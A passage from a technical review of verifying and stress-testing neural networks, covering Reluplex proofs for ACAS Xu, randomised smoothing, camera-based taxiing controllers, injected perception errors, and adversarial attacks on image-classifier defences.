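1. An engineer states the property as a box of inputs and a condition on the outputs, for example that "clear of conflict" never has the best score when an intruder is close and directly ahead. The verifier then looks for an input in the box that violates the condition.
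2. Working forwards from the limits of the box, the verifier calculates a lower and an upper bound for each neuron. If a ReLU's input is always positive or always negative, the ReLU is fixed on or off throughout the box.
3. If the bounds are too loose to settle the question, the verifier picks a ReLU that could be either on or off, and analyses the two cases separately. Each case adds a restriction that tightens the other bounds.
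4. If the bounds rule out a violation in every case, the property is true for the whole box. If the verifier finds a violating input, it returns this as a counterexample, which anyone can check by running the network. If time runs out first, the property remains undecided.

A network with two ReLUs shows why splitting helps. It calculates the absolute value of x:

|x| = relu(x) + relu(−x)

Suppose x lies between −1 and 1, and the property to prove is that the output never exceeds 1.5. The input to each ReLU lies between −1 and 1, so its output lies between 0 and 1. Adding these intervals gives an output between 0 and 2, which is too loose to prove the property. The bound is loose because interval arithmetic ignores that both ReLUs depend on the same x. The first outputs 1 only at x = 1 and the second only at x = −1, so they can't both output 1 at once.

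The verifier now splits on the first ReLU. If x is zero or more, the first ReLU outputs x and the second outputs 0, so the total is x, which is at most 1. If x is zero or less, the first outputs 0 and the second outputs −x, so the total is −x, which is also at most 1. The exact upper bound is therefore 1, and the property is true. If the property had required an output of at most 0.9, the verifier would have returned a counterexample such as x = 1.

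Many current verifiers first try a better bound. When z lies between −1 and 1, relu(z) is never above the straight line (z + 1)/2. The output is therefore at most

(x + 1)/2 + (−x + 1)/2 = 1

This gives the exact bound without splitting, because the two x terms cancel. In deeper networks the straight lines usually leave a gap, so the verifier still has to split.

Splitting can take a very long time because an ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLUs, which could in principle be on or off in 2³⁰⁰ (about 10⁹⁰) combinations. Katz and colleagues proved that the general problem is NP-complete, so nobody knows a method that is fast for every network. In practice, the box fixes many of the ReLUs as on or off, and each split can fix others.

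### What Reluplex proved and disproved

Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard method for solving systems of linear inequalities. It treats each ReLU's input and output as separate variables, temporarily lets their values violate the ReLU function, and repairs the violations one at a time. It splits a ReLU into its active and inactive cases only after repairing it five times. In the ACAS Xu networks, splitting about 10 per cent of the ReLUs often determined which case applied to all the others. On eight simple test problems with a four-hour limit, Reluplex solved each within 93 seconds, while the best of five general-purpose solvers solved three.

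Katz and colleagues then checked ten properties that an aircraft designer might want:

| Situation and required behaviour | Networks | Result | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Distant, much slower intruder: the score for clear of conflict stays below a threshold | 45 | 41 proofs, 4 undecided | 110 hours |
| 2. Same situation: clear of conflict is never the worst advisory | 36 | 1 proof, 35 counterexamples | 23 hours |
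| 3. Intruder straight ahead and approaching: never clear of conflict | 42 | 42 proofs | 7.8 hours |
| 4. Slower intruder straight ahead, flying away: never clear of conflict | 42 | 42 proofs | 3.5 hours |
| 5. Near intruder approaching from the left: strong right | 1 | Proof | 5.4 hours |
| 6. Intruder far enough away: clear of conflict | 1 | Proof | 50 hours |
| 7. Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | Undecided | – |
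| 8. Large vertical separation after "weak left": weak left or clear of conflict | 1 | Counterexample | 11 hours |
| 9. Nearby intruder after "weak right": strong left | 1 | Proof | 28 hours |
| 10. Far-away intruder after "strong left": clear of conflict | 1 | Proof | 5.5 hours |

In total, Reluplex found 130 proofs and 36 counterexamples and left five cases undecided. The decided cases took about ten days of computing.

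Reluplex found a counterexample to property 8, confirming a fault that simulations had already shown. The property concerned an intruder behind the aircraft and to its right, flying in roughly the same direction, with 100 seconds left before the two would lose vertical separation. For one such input, the network chose neither of the permitted advisories and disagreed with the lookup table. The researchers said they would correct the fault by retraining the network.

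The 35 counterexamples to property 2 led the researchers to reconsider the property. They decided that a network could reasonably rate "clear of conflict" as the worst option if the previous advisory had been a turn, since the networks strongly favour repeating the previous advisory. This explanation is plausible, but dropping the property leaves no limit on how strongly the networks may favour repetition. A replacement property would have to state that limit.

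Katz and colleagues also tested local robustness, meaning that the best advisory stays the same when each input value changes by at most δ. They checked one network at five arbitrary inputs, using five values of δ from 0.01 to 0.1. Three of the inputs were robust even at 0.1. The other two were robust at 0.025 but not at 0.05. Proofs took far longer for larger δ. For one input, the time rose from 6 seconds at δ = 0.01 to about four hours at δ = 0.1.

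These values probably refer to rescaled inputs, because Julian and colleagues trained their networks on inputs with a range of 1. If so, δ = 0.025 lets the distance change by up to about 1,500 feet and the angle by up to 9 degrees. A real distance sensor may be much more accurate than this and an angle sensor less accurate, so a box for an actual aircraft would need a different width for each input.

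Proving robustness around every possible input is even harder than proving it around a single input. The verifier has to compare two copies of the network with slightly different inputs, which doubles the number of ReLUs, and it can no longer restrict the inputs to a small box. Reluplex managed this only for small networks.

### Faster tools and larger networks

Verification has become much faster since 2017, partly because of newer hardware. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report on the latest round of an annual contest between verifiers. The round included 186 ACAS Xu tasks, with properties 1 to 4 now applied to all 45 networks. Three tools decided every task, including the five that Reluplex had left undecided, and produced 139 proofs and 47 counterexamples. The limit was 116 seconds per task,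 so the whole set takes at most six hours.

Two simpler entries in the contest show which parts of a verifier matter. SuperSimple searches for counterexamples and calculates linear bounds but never splits. It found 38 of the 47 ACAS Xu counterexamples but only 54 of the 139 proofs. SobolBox samples points in the box, searches near the most extreme outputs, and reports a property as true if it finds no violation. Its developer describes these answers as high-confidence but not proofs. The method worked well on ACAS Xu, but on networks that generate and assess road images it gave two wrong answers, apparently by reporting properties as true when other tools had found counterexamples.

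The next table shows the results of the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, which combines linear bounds with splitting.

| Networks | Parameters in each | Proofs | Counterexamples | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| CIFAR-100 photograph classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| VGG16 photograph classifier | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |

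Verifiers can now prove some properties of large image classifiers such as VGG16, which has about 10,000 times as many parameters as an ACAS Xu network. But the result depends heavily on the property. Some of the VGG16 tasks let only a single pixel change, which leaves most of the network's ReLUs fixed. The traffic-sign classifiers are far smaller, yet no tool proved any of their 45 properties, mainly because the classifiers were not robust. At least 36 of those properties have counterexamples, so they cannot be proved.

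Developers can train networks to be easier to verify, but this training makes them less accurate. One CIFAR-10 network was trained this way for changes of up to 8/255 in each pixel value. It classified 57.2 per cent of clean images correctly, and α,β-CROWN could prove correct classification under every permitted change for 35.5 per cent of the images. For changes of up to 2/255, the figures for a similar network were 83.5 and 66.0 per cent, and 658 of the second network's 10,000 test images were still undecided after 1,000 seconds each.

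Camera systems for cars are even harder to verify. The contest's object detector takes images of only 52 by 52 pixels, and its designers replaced most of the original network with a much smaller one. The driving model that Priyadershi and Frtunikj tested in fog has about 70 times as many parameters as VGG16.

### A statistical guarantee from random noise

Randomised smoothing gives a guarantee for a large classifier without analysing its neurons. The user adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of an image, runs the classifier on each copy and takes the most common label. This procedure is itself a classifier, called the "smoothed" classifier. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) proved a tight bound on how far an image must change before the smoothed classifier's label can change.

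Let p be the probability that the original classifier gives the most common label to a noisy copy, and suppose p is above one half. The label cannot change if the total length of the change, meaning the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values, is less than

R = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹ is again the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. For σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 2.33 and R is about 0.58.

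To see where the formula comes from, picture the noisy copies as a cloud centred on the image. Changing the image by a length r moves the whole cloud by r. The classifier's errors may lie anywhere, but they fill a share 1 − p of the original cloud. The move does the most damage if all the errors lie beyond a flat boundary at right angles to it. Because a share p of the original cloud lies on the near side, this boundary is σΦ⁻¹(p) from the original centre. After the move it is only σΦ⁻¹(p) − r from the new centre, and the probability of the original label has fallen to

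Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ )

This is above one half, so the label still wins the vote, as long as r is less than σΦ⁻¹(p). This limit on r is the same as Ford and colleagues' formula for the distance to a linear classifier's nearest error, with the error rate μ equal to 1 − p. The formula holds only approximately for an ordinary neural network, but smoothing makes it a guarantee because a flat boundary is the worst case, whatever shape the original classifier's errors have.

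The guarantee is statistical because the user has to estimate p from a sample. If all 1,000 noisy copies get the same label, p is at least 0.9931 with 99.9 per cent confidence, and R is about 0.62. If 100,000 copies all get the same label, R rises to about 0.95. There is still a one in 1,000 chance that the estimate of p is too high and the true radius is smaller.

With this method, Cohen and colleagues certified 49 per cent of ImageNet photographs as correctly classified under any change of length less than 0.5. At the time, no other certified defence worked on ImageNet. A change of length 0.5 could shift one of the 150,528 numbers in a typical ImageNet input by half its range, but if it is spread evenly over all of them, it shifts each by only about a third of one brightness level out of 255. Fog alters nearly every pixel by much more than that, so the certificate does not cover fog.

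The round region also poorly matches sensor errors that differ from one input to another. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes later methods that certify regions of other shapes by using other noise distributions. The guarantee applies only to the smoothed classifier, so the deployed system must run the network many times for each image, which may be too slow for a car or aircraft.

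### Errors that a proof can miss

Most verifiers treat a network's arithmetic as exact, but computers round numbers. In the common 32-bit format, 16,777,216 + 1 gives 16,777,216. Subtracting 16,777,216 then gives 0, but subtracting first and then adding 1 gives 1. Two programs that add the same numbers in a different order can therefore get different scores from the same network, and a tiny difference can change the advisory when the best two scores are almost equal.

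Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that rounding errors can invalidate a robustness guarantee for image classifiers. They first altered test images, then found violations near the altered versions. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) reports adversarial examples within the certified radius of unaltered test images. Both attacks searched for inputs where rounding mattered, and random sensor noise would probably produce such inputs very rarely. A developer who needs a strict proof can use a verifier that includes rounding errors in its bounds, as the competition entry PyRAT does for ordinary processors. Jia and Rinard also suggest networks that calculate with whole numbers.

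Reluplex lacked this protection. Katz and colleagues checked the accumulated rounding error every 5,000 steps and recalculated when it exceeded one millionth, but they acknowledge that this does not make the results strictly sound. In 2026, three separately developed tools agreed on the number of proofs and counterexamples for the ACAS Xu tasks, which makes a serious rounding error in those results unlikely.

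Verifiers can contain ordinary bugs too. The competition organisers recorded incorrect results or missing counterexamples for eight of the 13 tools. α,β-CROWN had one such case, on a set of networks with deliberately hidden counterexamples. For most tasks nobody knows the correct answer in advance, so a false proof goes unnoticed unless another tool finds a counterexample. Ladner and colleagues hope to eventually require proofs that a separate program can check.

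Even a correct proof about one network may not apply to the complete ACAS Xu system. The system allows for sensor error by averaging the scores of several possible states, weighted by how likely each is. Take two equally likely states, with the lowest score again the best:

| | Turn left | Turn right | Clear of conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| First state | 0 | 10 | 4 |
| Second state | 10 | 0 | 4 |
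| Average | 5 | 5 | 4 |

Clear of conflict is not the best advisory in either state, but it has the best average score, so the system would issue it. Properties 3 and 4, which only rule out clear of conflict, could fail in this way even though they hold for each network at every point in the box. A property that requires one particular advisory throughout the box, such as property 5, still holds after averaging if all the possible states lie in the box. Julian and colleagues also adjust the network's output scores, and an error in the time until loss of vertical separation could make the system select a different network. A proof for the complete system would have to include these steps.

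A more basic limit of local robustness is that a stable advisory can still be wrong. Properties such as property 5 avoid this by specifying the correct advisory, but someone has to know which advisory is correct for each box of inputs.

A correct advisory may also come too late to prevent a collision. Property 3 covers intruders 1,500 to 1,800 feet ahead, with the two aircraft flying toward each other at 960 feet per second or more. They would meet in less than a second, and a strong turn would move the aircraft only about 20 feet sideways in that time. Reluplex proved that the networks never output "clear of conflict" in this situation, but avoiding the collision depends on the advisories they gave several seconds earlier and on how the aircraft responded. Proving that the aircraft avoids a collision would require following its movement over time as well as the networks' output.

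## Image errors in TaxiNet, an aircraft steered by camera

The ACAS Xu proofs cover single decisions, but an aircraft's safety depends on a long series of them. Researchers often study such a series using TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing system that steers an aircraft along a runway using a camera on its right wing. A neural network estimates the aircraft's distance to the left or right of the centre line and its heading relative to that line from each image. A handwritten controller turns these estimates into a steering angle. Boeing's main requirement is that the aircraft stays within 1.5 metres of the centre line.

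Testing such a system properly requires a closed loop, in which each steering command affects the next camera image. A test on recorded images, like the one Priyadershi and Frtunikj ran on a driving model, can't show whether the vehicle later corrects an error or adds to it.

### One wrong image and a series of wrong images

A simple model of the aircraft is enough to show the difference. Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, use one with a speed v of 5 metres per second and a distance L of 5 metres between the front and back wheels. (This is Sydney Katz; Guy Katz led the work on Reluplex.) If p is the position to the right of the centre line in metres, θ the heading and φ the steering angle, then after a time Δt

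new p = p + v Δt sin θ

new θ = θ + (v/L) Δt tan φ

φ = −0.74 × (estimated p) − 0.44 × (estimated θ)

The control law makes sense only if its angles are in degrees. With one image per second and small angles, the heading changes by about φ degrees each second.

Suppose the aircraft starts on the centre line, pointing straight ahead, but the network always places it 2 metres too far to the right. The first steering angle is −0.74 × 2 = −1.48 degrees, so after one second the aircraft points 1.48 degrees to the left. During the next second it moves 5 × sin 1.48°, or 0.13 metres, to the left. The second image gives a steering angle of −1.48 + 0.44 × 1.48 = −0.83 degrees, so the aircraft turns further, to 2.31 degrees left. The table continues this calculation and compares the results with those for an error of the same size that alternates between right and left.

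| Time | Distance left of the centre line, constant error | Distance left of the centre line, alternating error |
|---|---|---|
| 2 s | 0.13 m | 0.13 m |
| 4 s | 0.56 m | 0.16 m |
| 6 s | 1.03 m | 0.15 m |
| 8 s | 1.41 m | 0.12 m |
| 10 s | 1.68 m | 0.09 m |
| 16 s | 2.00 m | 0.05 m |

With the constant error, the aircraft exceeds Boeing's 1.5-metre limit after nine seconds. It then settles about 2 metres to the left, where the network's estimate is zero and the controller therefore stops correcting. With the alternating error, each turn undoes most of the previous one. A single wrong image followed by correct ones would move the aircraft by at most 0.24 metres.

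The network's average error is 2 metres in both columns, so testing its accuracy on individual images could not distinguish the two. The National Academies criticise machine-learning research for usually evaluating a component only on its accuracy at its own task.

A constant heading error also moves the aircraft off the centre line. The aircraft settles where the two terms of the control law cancel, which is 0.44/0.74, or 0.59 metres, off the line for each degree of error, so an error of just over 2.5 degrees breaks the limit. Changing the multipliers on position and heading does not remove the problem. *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2025) calculates the worst-case effect of bounded estimation errors on this controller. With a large multiplier on position, the aircraft over-corrects and leaves the runway, and with a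 large one on heading, it can drift off course while its estimated heading looks correct.

### Shadows, dim light and a runway intersection

Real image errors often persist because their causes persist. In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020) looked for such causes in X-Plane, a commercial flight simulator. They ran TaxiNet about 4,000 times for 30 seconds each, randomly varying the time of day between 6 am and 6 pm, the cloud and rain, and the starting point. The aircraft could start up to 8 metres from the centre line and up to 30 degrees off course, so they relaxed the requirement to give it ten seconds to come within 1.5 metres of the line, after which it had to stay there.

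TaxiNet met this requirement in 55.2 per cent of runs and left the runway entirely in 9.1 per cent. When the researchers replayed the failed runs with the true position and heading in place of the network's estimates, every run succeeded, so the failures came from the network rather than the controller.

Plotting the results against each condition revealed three main causes of error. TaxiNet did badly in the dim light of early morning. It also veered off the runway about 1,450 metres along, where another runway crosses and interrupts the painted lines. Third, it performed poorly on clear afternoons, even though the runway was bright. The researchers noticed that the aircraft's own shadow entered the picture shortly after noon and moved across it during the afternoon. When they repeated the runs with shadows switched off in the simulator, the afternoon fluctuations disappeared. Nothing else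 had changed, so this is much stronger evidence that the shadow was responsible than a correlation with the time of day. A shadow moves slowly, so it probably pushes the estimate in the same direction for many images in a row.

Fremont and colleagues then retrained the network on new simulated images, keeping the number of images the same.

| Training images | Runs that met the requirement | Runs that left the runway |
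|---|---|---|
| Original set | 55.2% | 9.1% |
| Random sample of all conditions | 82% | 3.9% |
| Evenly spread sample of all conditions | 83% | 0.6% |
| Extra images of the intersection and the start of the runway | 86% | 0.5% |

Retraining removed the dependence on time of day and cloud. But the network in the last row still typically strayed by several metres at the intersection, and it did worse than the two above it on the rest of the runway. In another experiment, the researchers trained the network from the second row further on a set enlarged by a fifth. The success rate rose from 82 to 85 per cent when the added images were of general conditions, but fell to 73 per cent when they all showed the intersection. A developer who repairs one failure this way therefore has to repeat the whole test.

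With 4,000 runs, the sampling error on the 55.2 per cent is about 1.5 percentage points, but this applies to the simulated mix of conditions, which includes many difficult starts, and not to conditions at a real airport. The retrained networks also had an advantage because their training images came from the same simulator and largely the same range of conditions as the test. The random runs still produced failures that an engineer can understand and check on a real runway. Fremont and colleagues call TaxiNet a simple prototype not intended for deployment, and say a failure rate of 14 per cent is clearly not good enough.

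### Searching for a likely sequence of disturbances

Random runs are a poor way to find failures that need many small errors in a particular order. Julian, Lee and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing*, searched for such failures directly. They used the same simulator but trained their own, much smaller network. Each second it receives one greyscale image of 8 by 16 pixels, and it has only 32 ReLUs. In 400 ordinary runs under four cloud conditions, the aircraft was never more than about 1 metre from the centre line after 20 seconds.

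Adaptive stress testing treats the environment as an opponent that learns to make the system fail. At each step, a search algorithm chooses a disturbance a, and the simulator moves the aircraft forward. The aim is to

maximise p(a₁) × p(a₂) × … × p(aₙ), provided that the run ends in failure

where p(a) is the assumed likelihood of a disturbance. A run that ends without a failure receives a large penalty, which grows with the aircraft's distance from failing. The algorithm therefore learns to cause a failure first and to make it more likely second. Here, failure means being more than 10 metres from the centre line.

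Each image has 128 pixels, too many for the search algorithm to choose a change for each one separately. So the researchers used a neural network verifier to find the pattern that changes the steering most when no pixel may change by more than δ. The algorithm then had to choose only the size and direction of each disturbance.

On a pixel scale from 0 to 1, the search found no failure at δ = 0.027 but found one at 0.028, after 26 images. At 0.040, constantly pushing the steering to the left took the aircraft off the taxiway in 11 images. At 0.035, a constant push was too weak, but the search found a failure by steering right and then sharply left. With more error sizes available, it made the aircraft swing back and forth across the centre line until it left the taxiway. Alternating errors can therefore cause failure when their reversals add to the aircraft's existing swing, as they did in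 the search. In the hand calculation, the error reversed every second, before the aircraft could move far.

Random disturbances had much less effect. For each image, the researchers tried 5,000 random patterns with δ = 0.035 and kept the one that changed the steering most, but the aircraft never moved more than 5 metres from the centre line.

The search also showed that the network was easiest to mislead where the aircraft crossed the centre line in a gap between the painted dashes. When the researchers replayed the same strategy from different starting points, only the runs that crossed in a gap reached the edge of the taxiway. The disturbances darkened the lines at the taxiway's edges, so worn paint and wet surfaces would be sensible conditions to test next.

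"Likely" here means likely under p(a), which is assumed, not measured. p(a) treats each image's disturbance as independent of the last, which is wrong for a shadow or a dirty lens. It also depends only on the size of the disturbance, so it gives a carefully optimised pattern the same probability as random noise of the same size. The published scores imply a standard deviation of 0.01, so the failure at δ = 0.028 consists of 26 disturbances in a row, each of 2.8 standard deviations.

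The search also did not always find the most likely failure under its own assumptions. When it could choose between a left and a right disturbance of size 0.035, it found a failure with a log-likelihood of −148. When it could also leave an image unchanged, it found only a less likely failure, at −216, although the first one was still possible. A failure found this way is real within the simulator, but finding none at 0.027 does not prove that the aircraft is safe at that level.

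### A generative model in place of the camera

A proof has to cover every image the camera could take from a given position, but *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024) notes that no established method exists for describing that set of images mathematically. Katz and colleagues replaced the camera with a generative model, a neural network that produces a plausible image for a given position and heading. Two more inputs, called latent variables, account for differences between images taken from the same position, such as how much of a centre-line dash is visible.

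The researchers trained the model as a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one network generates images, a second learns to tell them from real ones, and both improve through the competition. The images treated as real were 10,000 pictures from the X-Plane flight simulator, covering a 200-metre stretch of runway. The researchers then trained a smaller network to imitate the generator, because verifiers could not handle the original.

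Joining the generator to the steering network gives a single network with four inputs instead of 128. The proof then has four steps:

1. Divide the possible positions and headings into 128 × 128 = 16,384 cells.
2. For each cell, use a verifier to bound the steering angles that the network can output for any generated image.
3. Use the equations of motion to find every cell the aircraft could enter next.
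4. Repeat from those cells. A starting cell is safe if no chain of cells leads off the runway.

For example, suppose that in one cell the aircraft is 1.0 to 1.2 metres right of the centre line, its heading is between 0 and 0.5 degrees, and the steering angle is between −2 and −1 degrees. One second later, its position must be between 1.0 and 1.24 metres and its heading between −2 and −0.5 degrees. The method must then consider every cell that overlaps this region. Because it allows any generated image at every step, it covers constant, alternating and carefully timed errors.

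Katz and colleagues proved that the aircraft stays on the runway from any starting position on it if its initial heading error is reasonably small. If the error is below 10 degrees, the aircraft also comes close to the centre within 16 seconds and stays there. The result was inconclusive for starting states near the edge with the aircraft pointing outwards, where it probably has too little room to turn. The proof uses the runway's 10-metre edges as its limit, which is weaker than Boeing's 1.5-metre requirement.

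The guarantee also applies only to images that the generator can produce. To check what this leaves out, the researchers calculated the distance from each training image to the nearest generated one. For the generator they chose, the worst match differed only slightly, in the angle of an edge line. An alternative generator had a common fault called mode collapse and produced only views between the dashes. A proof based on it could have missed failures that occur when a dash is in view.

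This check can't detect conditions that were missing from the training images. Katz and colleagues left other weather and times of day to future work, so their proof does not exclude failures caused by afternoon shadows or a runway intersection. They also narrowed the range of the latent variables from ±1 to ±0.8 after the first results, because the generator produced unrealistic images near the limits. The change hardly affected the distances to the training images, but narrowing the range in another case could leave a real failure outside what the proof covers.

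The combined network is still used to test verifiers, including in the 2026 competition that Ladner and colleagues report on. In *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) trained a better generator, whose latent variables represent physical quantities such as lighting, so that a proof covers a stated range of conditions. Its typical pixel error on runway images kept out of training was 0.032, compared with 0.041 for a generator of the same size from Katz and colleagues.

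Akinwande and colleagues also verified an emergency braking system for cars, using an older GAN in place of the camera. They divided the starting distances and speeds into 10,000 cells, proved 6,536 safe and found a failure in each of the other 3,464. An earlier method had left 38 per cent of the cells undecided. But this complete result relied on a poor imitation of the camera, since the GAN's images scored only 0.449 for structural similarity to the simulated camera's, where 1 means identical. The researchers acknowledge that even their better model has no formal guarantee of matching the camera it replaces, and they too used simulated images. The National Academies nevertheless see generative models as a promising way to verify systems against changes, such as weather, that simple pixel limits can't describe.

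### Which perception errors cause collisions

Another approach changes what the perception system reports to the controller, without using images. This requires no realistic camera model, but it can't show how often a real camera would cause each error. Jha and colleagues included such errors in their search for hazardous faults. Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues systematically compared six kinds of these errors in *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). Their simulated car had to cross a road between five other vehicles travelling at up to 54 km/h. They ran 8,695 simulations without added errors and 9,661 with them.

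Just over 1 per cent of the runs without added errors ended in a collision. The table shows the factor by which each kind of error multiplied the odds of a collision.

| Error in what the controller receives | Odds of a collision, relative to no added error |
|---|---|
| A real vehicle is missing | 5.20 |
| Every vehicle in one region is missing | 4.92 |
| All vehicles appear at the wrong angle | 2.52 |
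| A vehicle appears that does not exist | 2.23 |
| Information arrives late | 1.81 |
| Distances are wrong by a fixed proportion | 1.46 (not statistically significant) |

Effects varied widely around the averages. A delay of 0.29 seconds had no significant effect, but one of 0.58 seconds tripled the odds of a collision. Rotating the perceived positions by 25 degrees to the right multiplied the odds by 7.23, while the same rotation to the left had no significant effect. Missing the third vehicle, or detecting one that was not there, reduced collisions. These results probably depend on the direction and timing of the traffic at this one intersection.

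Persistent errors were worse than brief ones, as in the hand calculation. For intermittent errors, the simulator randomly set the error on or off about 70 times a second. For permanent errors, it did this once, so the error lasted for the whole run or never occurred. Both methods used the same probabilities, from 1 to 50 per cent, so errors were active for about 18 per cent of the time on average. The odds of a collision rose by a factor of 2.34 with intermittent errors and 3.86 with permanent ones. The second figure understates the danger of a permanent error, because about 82 per cent of the "permanent" runs contained no error. If those error-free runs had the normal collision rate, about one in five of the remaining runs ended in a collision.

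The same design casts doubt on Nascimento and colleagues' finding that added errors reduced the smallest distance to another vehicle from 8.62 to 7.02 metres on average. The reduction was almost as large when the probability of an error was 1 per cent (1.62 metres) as when it was 50 per cent (1.77 metres). At 1 per cent, nearly all the "permanent" runs had no added errors, so something else must have differed between the two groups of simulations. The collision figures look more reliable, since the odds of a collision did not rise significantly at error probabilities of 1 or 5 per cent.

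The controller was deliberately simple and used fixed rules to choose a gap in the traffic, so the errors might rank differently with another controller. A developer would need to repeat the experiment with the actual controller and combine the results with measurements of how often the perception system makes each error and how long each error lasts.

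## Adversarial tests of image-classifier defences

Julian and colleagues' search exposed a clear failure by steering the simulated aircraft off the taxiway. A search that finds no failure is harder to interpret, because either the model is robust or the search was poor. The best evidence of how easily people confuse the two comes from image classifiers. From 2018 to 2020, researchers re-tested dozens of classifiers whose developers had reported robustness to deliberate perturbations, and nearly always found failures the developers had missed.

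Most of these tests use CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes, and let an attacker change each pixel value by at most ε = 8/255, or about 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1. They assume the attacker knows the network's design and weights.

### Projected gradient descent

The fast gradient sign method changes an image in one large step. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps and recalculates the gradient after each. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, use this update rule:

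new x = Proj( x + α × sign(g) )

Here x is the current version of the image, g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, and α is the step size. Proj, the projection, moves the result to the nearest image in the perturbation set. If the set limits each pixel separately, the projection resets any pixel that has moved more than ε from its original value to the limit, and keeps every value between 0 and 1. (The method raises the loss, so "descent" refers to the loss with its sign reversed.)

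If a pixel starts at 0.500 and each step changes it by 2/255, or about 0.008, four upward steps bring it to 0.531, the limit. A fifth would bring it to 0.539, so the projection returns it to 0.531. If changes in other pixels reverse the gradient's sign, later steps can lower the pixel's value again, which a single-step attack does not allow.

PGD can get stuck at an image where no small step raises the loss. Testers therefore run the search several times, each from a different random point in the perturbation set, and count the classifier as failing on the original image if any run succeeds. Mądry and colleagues' results for a handwritten-digit classifier, with ε = 0.3, show how much difference this makes.

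| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 98.8% |
| Fast gradient sign method | 95.6% |
| PGD, 40 steps | 93.2% |
| PGD, 100 steps | 91.8% |
| PGD, 40 steps from each of 20 starts | 90.4% |
| PGD, 100 steps from each of 20 starts | 89.3% |

The network is the same in every row, so a tester who stopped at the second row would have overstated its robust accuracy by at least six percentage points.

Mądry and colleagues also ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points on each of several images, and the final losses were similar. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better than PGD. This has proved roughly right for their own networks, but it depends on the gradient pointing towards inputs that the network misclassifies, and many later defences prevented that.

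### Training on worst-case images

Adversarial training uses the same search to improve the network. With w for the network's weights, L for the loss and S for the perturbation set, the aim is to

minimise over w the average of [ max L(w, x + δ, y) over all δ in S ]

The maximum inside the brackets is the attack, and the minimisation outside is ordinary training. For each batch of images, the algorithm runs PGD against the current network and then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the altered images. Danskin's theorem justifies the second step if the loss is smooth and the attack finds the true maximum. Neither condition quite holds for a neural network, but the loss on altered images still fell steadily in Mądry and colleagues' experiments.

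Training a network against a weak attack does little to protect it from stronger ones. A network trained with the fast gradient sign method and a large ε learned to handle the narrow range of images that this method produces, but had no robustness to PGD. Goodfellow and colleagues trained and tested with the same one-step method, so their earlier success is little evidence of robustness to stronger attacks.

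Adversarial training also needs a larger network, because a boundary that stays at least ε away from every image has a more complicated shape. Small networks trained against PGD assigned every image to the same class. On CIFAR-10, a network with layers ten times wider than the original reached 87.3 per cent accuracy on clean images, compared with 95.2 per cent after ordinary training. Its accuracy under 20 steps of PGD was 45.8 per cent. Mądry and colleagues called the robustness significant but "still far from satisfactory".

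### Nine defences with and without useful gradients

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from papers accepted at that year's International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). The developers claimed robustness against an attacker with full access to the network, but offered no mathematical proof. Seven of the defences made gradient attacks fail without removing the inputs that fool the network, an effect Athalye and colleagues call "obfuscated gradients". Their attacks defeated six of these seven completely and the other partially.

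One of the six, thermometer encoding, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 and 0.67 both become 1111110000, so a tiny change in the pixel usually has no effect on the network and the gradient is zero. Using an attack designed for such inputs, the developers reported 80 per cent accuracy at ε = 0.031 when they combined the encoding with adversarial training. Athalye and colleagues ran the network normally but used a smooth approximation of the encoding to calculate the gradient. Accuracy fell to 30 per cent, compared with the roughly 50 per cent they measured for adversarial training alone. The encoding had made the network less robust, probably because the network had trained against an attack that rarely found the worst images.

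In the developers' own tests, images built to fool a different network reduced accuracy to 67 per cent, while the direct attack left it at 80 per cent. An attacker with full access can also use the other network's images, so the direct attack must have been poor.

Other defences relied on randomness. One resized each image by a random amount and added a random border, so the gradient differed each time. Its developers reported 32.8 per cent accuracy under their strongest attack and called an attack on a larger range of random choices "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues reduced the accuracy to zero by averaging the gradient over many random choices at each step of their attack.

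A third group passed the image through so many calculations that the gradient vanished or became enormous. PixelDefend, for example, uses a generative model to replace the input with a similar but more probable image. Its accuracy fell from a claimed 46 per cent to 9 per cent when the attack calculated gradients without this step. The two defences without misleading gradients used forms of adversarial training, and Athalye and colleagues could not refute the developers' claims for either.

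Misleading gradients can also occur where nobody intended a defence. The input transformations that Athalye and colleagues defeated included JPEG compression and rounding pixel values to fewer levels. A car's camera software may round, resize or compress images for ordinary reasons. A manufacturer that runs plain PGD through such software could get a reassuring result only because the gradient is zero.

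### Thirteen attacks fitted to thirteen defences

By 2020, nearly all developers of new defences tried to break them with attacks designed for the specific defence. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) nevertheless defeated all thirteen defences they selected from three leading conferences, without needing new techniques. They typically worked out which part of the defence had stopped the developers' attack, then chose a simpler loss function that avoided it.

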